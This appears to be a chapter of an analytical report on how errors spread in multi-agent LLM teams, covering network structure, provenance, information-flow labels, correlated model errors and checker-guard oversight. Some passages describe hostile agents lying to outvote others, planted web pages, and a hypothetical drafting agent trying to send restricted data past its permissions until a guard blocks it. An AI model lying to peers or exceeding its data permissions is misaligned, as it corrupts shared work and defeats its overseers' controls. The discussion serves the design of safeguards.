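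Stating everything is practical when each agent holds eight short facts, as in the evacuation task, but not when each has read a hundred pages. The procedure in the third row is more realistic. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the current favourite may be wrong. Each then summarises the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. A rule seems necessary because asking agents to share works much less well. On three tasks, prompting GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy only to 47 per cent.

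Larger groups may need such a procedure more. Free discussion improved accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. This trend is rough, because only five tasks had groups of seven, and they were not the same tasks that had groups of three. *Consilience* (2026), which proposes a way to control communication in these tasks, adds that a group must decide when a consensus has enough support to end the discussion.

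Agents can judge independently and still pool facts if they share their evidence early and wait to share their conclusions. Two battery agents could each record a figure and its source privately, publish them at the same moment, and then discuss what the report should state. But the facts in these tasks are all true, so the results don't show how well early sharing works when an agent lies. In the moved-object stories, most of the damage from a liar came at the step where agents read one another's reports.

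### Limiting who hears whom

All ten battery agents work from one notes file. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists this kind of shared pool as one of four common arrangements, alongside layers, a central coordinator and decentralised links. If the team had kept two notes files, each read by half of the coders and drafters, the error would have reached only one half, and the two halves would have produced conflicting summaries. But a useful correction would also have reached only one half.

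The philosopher Kevin Zollman made the best-known argument for fewer links in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his example, four medical researchers know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better or worse. They put the probability that it is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both trials come out slightly against it. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each trial multiplies the odds that it is better by two-thirds.

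If all four researchers see both trials, even the most optimistic one's confidence in the new treatment falls to 46 per cent. They all return to the old treatment, and because they learn nothing about the new one by using the old one, they never discover the mistake. If the optimist had seen only her own trial, her confidence would have stayed at about 56 per cent and she would have run another trial.

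Zollman simulated groups of three to ten researchers. Researchers arranged in a ring, each hearing only two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than those in groups where everyone heard everyone, but they took much longer. He then tried every possible network of up to six researchers and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed. In four of the five most reliable networks of six, removing any link would have split the group in two.

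Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* Zollman had assumed that the old treatment works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and the later simulations began with 1,000 trials per researcher per round. The simulated researchers therefore had to tell a rate of 50.1 per cent from one of 49.9, a difference of two successes in 1,000, when chance alone typically shifts the count by about 16. When the new treatment's rate was raised to 52.5 per cent, the difference grew to 50 successes, and the ring lost its advantage in groups of ten. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the full network reached the truth in 99.12 per cent of runs, after an average of 20 rounds, while the ring reached it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

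Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse links help only when the group is small, each batch of data is small and the options are nearly alike. In this model, they found the ring slower but never less reliable. But full connection did better in a related model where researchers often try the option they think is worse. In a 2016 preprint of the paper, they called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase that is not in the published abstract. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) found that simulated researchers who discount their neighbours' evidence also take longer to reach the truth.

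A team of ten agents is small enough for Zollman's problem to arise. Suppose the three coding agents can predict battery life with an established formula or a new simulation, and all three abandon the simulation after two poor runs. They might have kept using it if they had not shared results for the first few rounds. Running the simulation many more times before reporting would probably work as well and lose less time, because larger batches of data shrink the advantage of sparse links. Neither measure would have caught the mistaken 1.4, because Zollman's model is about researchers who each produce new evidence, and in the battery case one agent read the source and the rest relied on its reading. Fewer links would have limited how far the mistake spread but would not have led a second agent to read the source.

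Tests on language-model agents tend to support a moderate number of links. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while still passing on useful information. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) presents a system that chooses the links as a debate proceeds. The paper reports better reasoning and fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than in debates where every agent hears every other.

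These comparisons are hard to interpret. Removing links also removes messages, so unless the experimenter holds the number of messages constant, a sparse network may do better only because its agents read less. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, that one change of architecture can alter the links, shared files and oversight together. Debates in which every agent starts with the same question and material also cannot show what a group loses when its agents stay silent, because no agent holds a fact that the others lack.

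Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, try to predict from a network's shape how it will behave. They put the weight that each agent gives to each other agent into a matrix P and compute

M = (I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

The matrix M adds up one agent's influence on another along paths of every length, with γ, a number below one, shrinking the contribution of longer paths. M's condition number ranked the networks perfectly by how well they withstood disturbances, but its spectral radius ranked them in exactly the wrong order for the errors they accumulated. The comparison covered only a chain, a star and a mesh. A perfect ranking of three networks comes up by chance one time in six, so this is not yet a tool for choosing a network.

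Anthropic compared open communication with the extreme case of removing every link between agents. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided which findings were valid and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. Isolated agents, each assigned a different part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million.

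However, the isolated agents were told to search only the core directories of each project, and about half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws per token. Much of the group's advantage may therefore come from the freedom to choose where to look, although its members also built tools and specialised in kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and the group missed nine that the isolated agents found, so there is a case for running both. Mistakes also do unusually little harm in this task. An agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't damage another agent's search, whereas an agent that writes a wrong figure in the battery notes spoils the work of everyone who uses it.

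### Attaching provenance to every claim

With a provenance rule, the battery entry might read: "yearly loss 1.4 per cent; source, laboratory test, page 12; read by agent 2 on Monday; no other agent has opened the source." If five agents repeated the figure, they would all cite the same page, so a reader could see that they amount to one report and multiply the odds once instead of five times. The reviewer could not reasonably mark the figure "confirmed" while no other agent had opened the source. The rule does not prevent the slip, since the entry would still give the wrong number alongside the right page, but it makes the slip easy to find because anyone who doubts the figure has only one page to check.

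Several designs build such records into shared memory. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), each entry holds its content, its owner, who may read it, an optional trust label, and references to its source and to the earlier entries it derives from. If the team later withdraws an entry, software can follow the references to everything built on it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, calls provenance for agents' memory underdeveloped. It recommends that each entry also record its conflicts with newer evidence and how agents later used it.

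Records of where a claim came from are most likely to disappear when an agent summarises. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, reports that provenance is usually the first thing lost when memory is condensed, because many sourced entries become one summary without a source. A single report can then reappear and be mistaken for corroboration. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that a chain of handovers can lose the record of origin that a later decision depends on, even when each exchange is valid by itself.

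In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether attaching a record to a claim helps keep its meaning intact. They passed claims that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts through chains of five agents. Each agent had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next, although it had no means of verifying anything. In chains of five different models, 31 per cent of the claims kept their meaning to the end, and 21 per cent ended up contradicting the original. When each claim came with a record of its support status, source, evidence and history, 96 per cent kept their meaning. In chains of a single model, adding the record raised the share from 63 to 97 per cent.

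The improvement is large, but the study measured how faithfully agents passed on a claim, not whether the claim was true. A chain that carried 1.4 unchanged through all five agents would have scored perfectly, whether or not it was true. Cao and Dou also did not test whether agents trusted a claim less when its record marked it as unsupported. Part of the improvement may come from the format, since agents with records had to return the claim in a fixed field while the others wrote free text. The study did not test the parts of the scheme separately, and all five models were small and open.

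Agents were also unreliable record-keepers. In the mixed chain, Mistral 7B returned a complete and correct record only 65 per cent of the time. That is a reason to have ordinary software write the record wherever it can, for example by logging which file an agent opened, so that the history does not depend on what the agent copies.

Even an accurate record does not show which of two conflicting sources is right. Yan and colleagues traced statements back to their origins and found that, by the last round, more than half of the agents without first-hand knowledge of the final move were drawing on both the honest report and the false one. Fewer than 45 per cent of the agents that drew on both voted for the true location. The outside observers went back to the original reports in their second round of comments but could not tell which was true.

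*Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes grading the agents that relay a claim as well as recording them. It borrows from the Islamic scholarship on reports about the Prophet Muhammad, which examines both the chain of narrators (*isnad*) and the reliability of each narrator (*rijal*). The framework is for wikis that AI models compile from sources, which closely resemble the battery report. The designer of such a wiki knows where agents transform claims, so software can record each transformation. When a careful agent and a careless one disagree, grades would help the team choose between them, but they would not reveal the first mistake by an agent with a good record.

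### Keeping unverified claims out of shared memory

A stricter rule keeps a claim out of the notes until it passes a check. Computer security has had a theory of such rules since the 1970s. Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model gives every piece of data a label, orders the labels, and lets data move only where that order allows. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model applies the idea to integrity, or how trustworthy the data is. *SPA* (2026) states the principle that low-integrity data should not influence actions that need high-integrity inputs.

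Suppose the battery team gives a laboratory test level 2, a manufacturer's brochure level 1 and an anonymous forum post level 0. A result takes the lowest level among its inputs:

level(result) = min(level(input 1), …, level(input n)).

If a program multiplies the test's capacity loss by a price from the forum, the yearly cost it produces has level 0. The published summary accepts only level 1 or above, so a guard blocks that cost from entering it. Data may always move to a less trusted place, such as a scratch file, but it needs an approved check to move to a more trusted one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal language for agent programs, makes this check an explicit step called endorsement. Labels can also carry more detail than *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) starts from, which is two levels, trusted and untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes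 a scheme in which a value's label lists every source that has affected it, so combining two values combines their lists.

Applied mechanically, the rule would not have caught the battery error. The entry's only input was the laboratory test, which has the highest level, so 1.4 would have received the highest level too. Labels record where data came from, so relying on them means assuming that the data was processed correctly. That is reasonable for a program that copies a number, but not for a language model. The team would have to give everything a model writes a low level until it passes a check. A simple guard can check a number by opening the cited page. Here it would find 4.1 where the entry has 1.4 and reject the entry.

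Software can track which inputs went into each output of an ordinary program, but paraphrased text is much harder to label. If a drafting agent reads forty trusted entries and one forum post and then writes twenty sentences, any word it read may have influenced any sentence it wrote, so the only safe assumption is that all twenty depend on the forum post. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls the result "label explosion". After a few handovers, every document carries every source's label, and the labels can no longer be used to tell documents apart. The guard then blocks nearly all the team's work, or somebody approves it in bulk, which makes "approved" as uninformative as "confirmed" was.

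The check also becomes harder. The sentence "the battery keeps most of its capacity for over a decade" contains no figure for a guard to look up. The claim may come from the test, the forum or the model's training, and information from training has no label.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that labels could estimate how much each source contributed to an output, instead of recording only that it might have contributed. It also suggests that signed documents from a known author could justify a higher level. Both ideas are directions for research more than working solutions. A cruder remedy, already available, is to give the drafting agent only the entries it needs for one paragraph. The forum post then lowers the level of that paragraph instead of the whole chapter, but the drafting agent cannot see the rest of the report and may contradict it.

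A gate on shared memory also shuts out true claims that nobody has checked yet, and its design determines which ones. If an entry needs a second agent to agree with it, the gate excludes the facts that hidden-profile tasks depend on, because only one agent holds each of them. The agent that knows about the dam could never add that fact to the notes. A gate that asks for a source admits a fact that only one agent holds, as long as the agent can show where it came from. Some facts will have no source that a guard can open, and the team might keep those in a separate file marked as unverified. But agents that had only the shared memory to go on asserted a single false entry almost every time, so it would be unwise to rely on them to heed the mark. A guard should also stop claims in that file from reaching the published version.

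Few of these schemes have been independently tested. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports measurements on a live service, MemClaw, but the same researchers designed both the service and the tests. MemClaw controls who may read an entry, which version is current and how it spreads, and records where it came from. *Always-On Agents* describes MemLineage, which keeps a graph of how each memory derives from others and a log that reveals tampering, and refuses actions that derive from untrusted outside sources. That would protect the battery team from a planted web page, but not from an agent's misreading of a trusted document.

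*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* describes the most ambitious scheme, which is still a proposal. The system would store each agent's beliefs outside the model, in a graph that software can inspect. Before an agent changed a belief, the system would record the change, the evidence for it and whether the source was reliable, and would decide whether the new belief should persist and spread. A "cognitive firewall" would limit or reject changes that have weak evidence but strong psychological pressure behind them, such as an appeal to the user's self-image. The proposal also covers staged agreement. For example, a seller might run a group of agents that bid against one another to make an item look scarce. A buyer's agent should ask whether the bidders are independent before treating their interest as evidence.

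The paper acknowledges problems with false alarms, scale and misuse. The battery error exposes another gap. The entry came with a respectable source and no pressure, so a firewall that looks for weak evidence combined with manipulation would probably have let it through. To stop it, the system would have to compare the claim with the cited page. A program can do that for a number, but checking a paraphrase requires judging whether it follows from the source, and in a team of agents another language model usually makes that judgment.

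## Using different models and viewpoints to avoid shared mistakes

Having a second agent read every source catches a mistake only if that agent doesn't make the same one. The earlier estimate that two battery agents would both misread the same figure only once in 2,500 assumed that their mistakes were independent. If their mistakes instead have a correlation of 0.5, because both agents are copies of one model and struggle with the same badly scanned tables, both will misread about one figure in a hundred. In a report with 200 figures, that is about two errors, compared with about four for a single reader. If both agents also arrive at the same wrong number, their readings match and the reviewer gets no warning.

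### What independent judges add

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a group can judge better than its members. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right, which has probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four of the five agents are right. Eleven such agents would be right almost 99 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 as the group grows. This result, Condorcet's jury theorem, requires each agent to be right more than half the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time, and a larger group is right even less often.

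The theorem also requires independence. Statisticians express the loss from correlation as an effective number of judges. If n estimates each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). Independent estimates would give σ²/n, so the n correlated estimates are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten agents with r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As n grows the formula approaches 1/r, so no number of these agents ever counts as more than two.

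The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to votes. Suppose a group of agents all follow one shared judgement half the time and judge independently the other half, which also gives a correlation of 0.5. If every judgement is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of five agents is right 87 per cent of the time. A majority of even a million such agents would be right only 90 per cent of the time, which is worse than five independent ones. Other patterns of dependence give other numbers, but *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) proves that an upper bound on the majority's error rises with the correlation.

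### Programs written separately

Long before language models existed, engineers tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority output. Some blockchains encourage operators to run different client programs for a similar reason.

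For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at two universities wrote the versions without communicating. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random ones. Versions failed on the same tests more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

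Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a theoretical reason in 1985. Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions people might write that fail on input x. Two versions written separately then fail together with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs. The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose a tenth of inputs defeat half of all versions and the rest defeat none. Each version fails on 5 per cent of inputs, so independence predicts that two versions fail together on 0.25 per cent. They actually do so on 2.5 per cent. The programmers need not copy one another for this to happen, as long as they find the same things hard.

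Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to versions produced by two different methods. In the extended model, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accuses some critics of misstating what the two had done. Their original claim was about independence, not about whether voting helps at all, and it concerned only "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", as quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle. Les Hatton later argued that several versions can be worth having even when they share faults.

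The result matters most where a designer needs independence to justify a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence in that range. Testing a claim of one failure in a billion hours would take about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. These positions are compatible because voting may remove most failures without justifying a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

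*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, there were 429 tests on which two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which can be different.

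Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. When two of the three programs shared the circle mistake, the vote could fail on as many as 419 tests.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides a more general measurement, using 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any failure from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that would have occurred if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that share of the possible gain fell below 30 per cent.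 The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

### How alike AI models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

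The random baseline is probably too low, because many questions have one especially plausible wrong answer that even models with nothing in common would tend to give. Such answers are unlikely to explain every case of agreement, though. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

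Shared errors also distort grading. When a model grades answers by comparing them with its own answers, it passes a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. The judges in this study therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour similar models in general. They measure similarity by how much two models agree beyond what would be expected by chance, given their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time are both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If they match on 91 per cent, their score is 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model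 gives to each option.

Across nine judge models, Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' real accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

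Later work mostly agrees. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in financial markets, reports that two capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that different vendors' models converge because they learn from overlapping public text, some derive from the same base models, and developers evaluate them on the same tests.

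Sharing a developer does make models more likely to agree on wrong answers, but the size of the effect differs between the leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised this agreement by only 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5. On the leaderboard with 349 models, sharing a developer added 7 points, sharing an architecture added 8, and accuracy had a smaller effect.

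Some of the most striking figures also measure more than shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. By the effective-number formula, those three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. But if an event was a toss-up, good forecasters would all say 50 per cent and so would all have the same error. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates that five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones. That calculation seems to count agreement on correct answers as well as on mistakes, in which case five perfect models would count as one.

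The opposite error is to mistake low accuracy for diversity. If two independent models are each right 60 per cent of the time, exactly one of them will be right on 48 per cent of questions. If each is right 95 per cent of the time, that figure falls below 10 per cent. The weaker pair looks more diverse, although both pairs are fully independent. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) warns that standard measures confuse diversity with capability in this way. A team choosing models would do better to test them on questions with known answers and compare which ones they get wrong, after allowing for their accuracy. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also advises against judging diversity by counting providers or model families.

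### When everyone agrees

*Scaling Sameness*, from Australia's Gradient Institute, argues that correlated failure is hard to notice because it looks like successful checking. Every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion, and none raises a problem. The paper suggests treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or novel question as a possible warning sign.

If the five agents, each right 80 per cent of the time, make independent mistakes, their unanimous verdict is wrong about once in a thousand times. If they follow a shared judgement half the time, it is wrong 15 per cent of the time. Unanimity is then only slightly better evidence than one agent's word, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Given the warning, a reviewer should not mark the figure "confirmed" because the agents agree, but should not prefer the opposite answer either.

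Similar agents can make the same choices as well as share the same beliefs. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. Agents that were free to build anything impressive mostly chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate.

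Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which cut their total rewards.

These examples have no human comparison group, and Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because their contexts and developers will differ. Still, if ten copies of a model can each choose which source to double-check, they may well all choose the same one. Assigning each agent a different source avoids this without changing the model.

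### Which differences reduce shared errors

The easiest way to vary agents is to give each one a different persona in its prompt. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert when they judged whether evidence supports a claim. Across six datasets, the correlations between pairs were 0.52, 0.65 and 0.86, so the three personas were equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. The sceptic added variety on some datasets, where the correlation between its errors and the advocate's was as low as 0.29, but on another dataset that correlation was 0.98.

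Giving agents different personas also did little to improve results in tests. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) drew groups of ten from a library of 20 personas and found that more varied groups performed no better. In *MARS* (2025), giving personas to reviewing agents improved results only marginally, and on only one benchmark. Reviewers told to be aggressive criticised correct answers, which led the agent that combined the reviews to change them.

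In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared personas and models directly. They tested groups of two to 16 agents on seven benchmarks, using three small open models. The table gives the best average accuracy, in per cent, reached at any group size.

| What differs between agents | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5 | 65.5 |
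| Personas | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Models | 71.5 | 71.3 |
| Models and personas | 76.9 | 77.4 |

Two agents that differed in both model and persona did better than 16 identical ones. Varying the personas added almost nothing when all the agents used the same model, but about five points when the models also differed. The comparison is biased towards mixing because the first two rows average the results of the three models, and a mixed group could beat that average without beating the best of the three. The result also may not hold for larger models.

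The same experiment shows how varied wording can mislead. On a benchmark of science questions, the researchers estimated from the agents' text how many distinct lines of reasoning a group contained. Giving agents different personas raised that estimate more than three times as much as using different models did, but it improved voting accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for different models.

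Prompts can help more when they change the method. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gave a model twelve prompts, each aimed at a different aspect of a proof's correctness, and combined the verdicts. This worked better than repeating the best single prompt twelve times or merging all twelve into one long prompt. These prompts probably differ from personas in that each gives the model different work to do. In the battery team, one agent could read the capacity loss from the summary table while another calculates it from the test's raw measurements. If the first agent misread the table, their answers would differ. Using an ordinary program for the calculation would make the two methods even more different, since it shares none of a language model's tendencies.

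There are strong reasons to give agents different information, but less direct evidence that it helps. Two models that read the same wrong page will both report its error, however different they are. In debates that Becker and colleagues ran on common-sense questions, a false passage did far less harm when it misled only one agent. A second battery agent could therefore look for an independent test of the same product. The result of that test might differ for legitimate reasons, such as the temperature, so someone would have to decide whether a conflict reflects an error.

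None of these differences helps when the task itself is specified wrongly. If the battery team's instructions define the end of a battery's life incorrectly, every model and method that follows them will produce the wrong lifetime. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes this point about software, where separate versions of a program protect only against faults that the specification can expose.

### Does diversity beat ability?

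Lu Hong and Scott Page made a much stronger claim in 2004, which people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, a group searches for the best solution to a problem. Each member uses a fixed rule to improve the solution it receives until the rule finds nothing better, then passes the solution on. The search ends when no member can improve it.

Suppose one solver reaches the best solution from nine starting points out of ten, and another from only seven, but the second can make progress wherever the first gets stuck. Ten copies of the first solver fail as often as one copy, but a group with both kinds fails less often. The theorem generalizes this example. Under its assumptions, if one draws enough solvers from a varied pool, a randomly chosen group will outperform a group of the same size made up of the best individuals.

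In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem has little content. The pool in the proof is so large that the "best individuals" are all copies of the single best solver, while the random group eventually contains every kind. The random group predictably wins, because copies of one solver add nothing. Thompson also objected to a simulation in the same paper, in which random groups of solvers slightly outperformed groups of top scorers on a circle of random values. She attributed this to randomness in the solvers' search rules and rejected any conclusion about diversity in human groups.

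The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation's result, because a random draw tends to produce a group with many different search rules. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found in the same year that the result depends on the problem. Groups of top scorers can do better when neighbouring solutions have similar values, so that a rule that works in one place tends to work elsewhere. It is still defensible to say that near-copies add little to a group, and that a weaker but different member can sometimes contribute more than another copy of the best one.

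Hong and Page also assume that solvers can always tell which of two solutions is better, so a poor suggestion does no harm. This assumption matters more for AI agents. It roughly holds for code with a complete set of tests, but not for the battery figure, which an agent cannot judge without the source.

The experiments on AI models fit the modest version of the claim. In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had three small models work in sequence on general-knowledge and arithmetic questions. A mixed trio, which included a much weaker model, scored one to three points higher than three copies of the strongest model. After the researchers trained the groups with rewards for contributing, this advantage mostly disappeared, and in one comparison the three copies scored eight points higher than the mixed trio.

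*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes a program that learned how much weight to give each of 15 models. A model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy rank. The program needed questions with known answers to learn the weights, and most agent teams have few of those in their area of work.

### Weak and hostile members

A group that gives every agent an equal vote can be less accurate than its best agent. Suppose one agent is right 95 per cent of the time and two others are right 70 per cent of the time, all independently. A majority of the three is right 89 per cent of the time, so the group would do better to ignore the two weaker agents. Correlated errors make this worse, and *RAL2M* (2026) warns that several weak models with similar errors can outvote a strong one. The order in which models answer also matters. When Liang and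 colleagues had models answer in sequence, general-knowledge scores were 69 to 78 per cent when one of the two stronger models answered last, and 44 to 56 per cent when the weakest did.

A diversity score can hide this drawback. Page has popularised the identity that the squared error of a group's average estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. For the earlier estimates of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9 per cent, with a true loss of 4, the average squared error is 5.4 and the variance is 4.4, so the group's squared error is 1. The estimate of 9 accounts for most of the variance, but without it the group's average would be exactly right.

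A hostile agent can look even more valuable. If it lies exactly when the others are right, its errors have a perfect negative correlation with theirs, the best possible score on that measure. Yet replacing one of the five 80 per cent agents with one that always votes wrongly lowers the majority's accuracy from 94 to 82 per cent. A team can require a minimum accuracy on questions with known answers before it considers how different a candidate is. That would exclude a merely weak agent, but not one that answers the test questions honestly and later lies about figures that nobody has checked.

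## Separating the agent that acts from the agent that checks

Because entry tests cannot exclude every dishonest agent, a team also needs a way to stop individual actions. James Madison addressed a similar problem in 1788, while the American states debated a constitution that divided power between a legislature, an executive and courts. He argued in *The Federalist 51* that written boundaries would not keep each branch within its powers, and that each branch also needed "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others". To protect those motives, he wanted the members of one branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and no control over their pay.

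Madison allowed exceptions, including one for judges. Because judges need special qualifications, he thought finding qualified people mattered more than keeping the other branches out of the choice. Judges also hold office permanently, which soon ends any dependence on whoever appointed them.

In a team of agents, one agent can propose an action, a checker can judge it, and a guard can permit or block it. A record that none of them can alter shows who had authority to do what. Giving the checker and guard the means to resist the proposing agent is fairly easy. If only the guard has the password to the publishing system, no other agent can publish without its permission, but a drafting agent that also had the password could ignore the checker's verdict. Giving them a motive to resist is harder, because a language model has no office to defend. The nearest equivalent is whatever its training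 and instructions favour, and a checker told to help finish the battery report has much the same aim as the agent that wrote it.

Suppose a laboratory gives the battery team its raw measurements on condition that the team not share them without the laboratory's permission. A drafting agent wants to send the file to another company's agent, which draws better charts. It submits a request that names the file, the recipient and the purpose. The checker reads the request and approves it because better charts would improve the report. The guard then looks up who owns the file and what the owner has allowed, finds no permission from the laboratory, and blocks the transfer. Logging software that the agents cannot edit records the request, the approval, the block and the reason for the block. The drafting agent can then ask the laboratory for permission or draw the chart itself.

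The guard works here because it only has to look up a fact. It would still have let an authorised agent publish the false figure of 1.4 per cent, because it checks permissions, not measurements. The checker is supposed to catch that error, but it can make mistakes or accept a bad argument.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the agents propose 1,000 actions, 10 of which are bad, and a checker stops 90 per cent of the bad actions and 5 per cent of the good ones. It stops 9 bad actions and about 50 good ones, so only about 15 per cent of the actions it stops are bad.

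In general, if b is the share of actions that are bad, s the share of bad actions that the checker catches and f the share of good actions that it wrongly flags, then the share of justified alarms is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

If the agents improve until only one action in 1,000 is bad, fewer than 2 per cent of the same checker's alarms are justified, so the checker looks worse even though only the agents have changed.

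Such a checker, which stops 9 bad actions but causes 50 needless delays, is still worth having if the average bad action does more than about five and a half times as much harm as the average delay. It is therefore probably worth using to catch a false battery life before publication, but not to catch a clumsy sentence in a draft.

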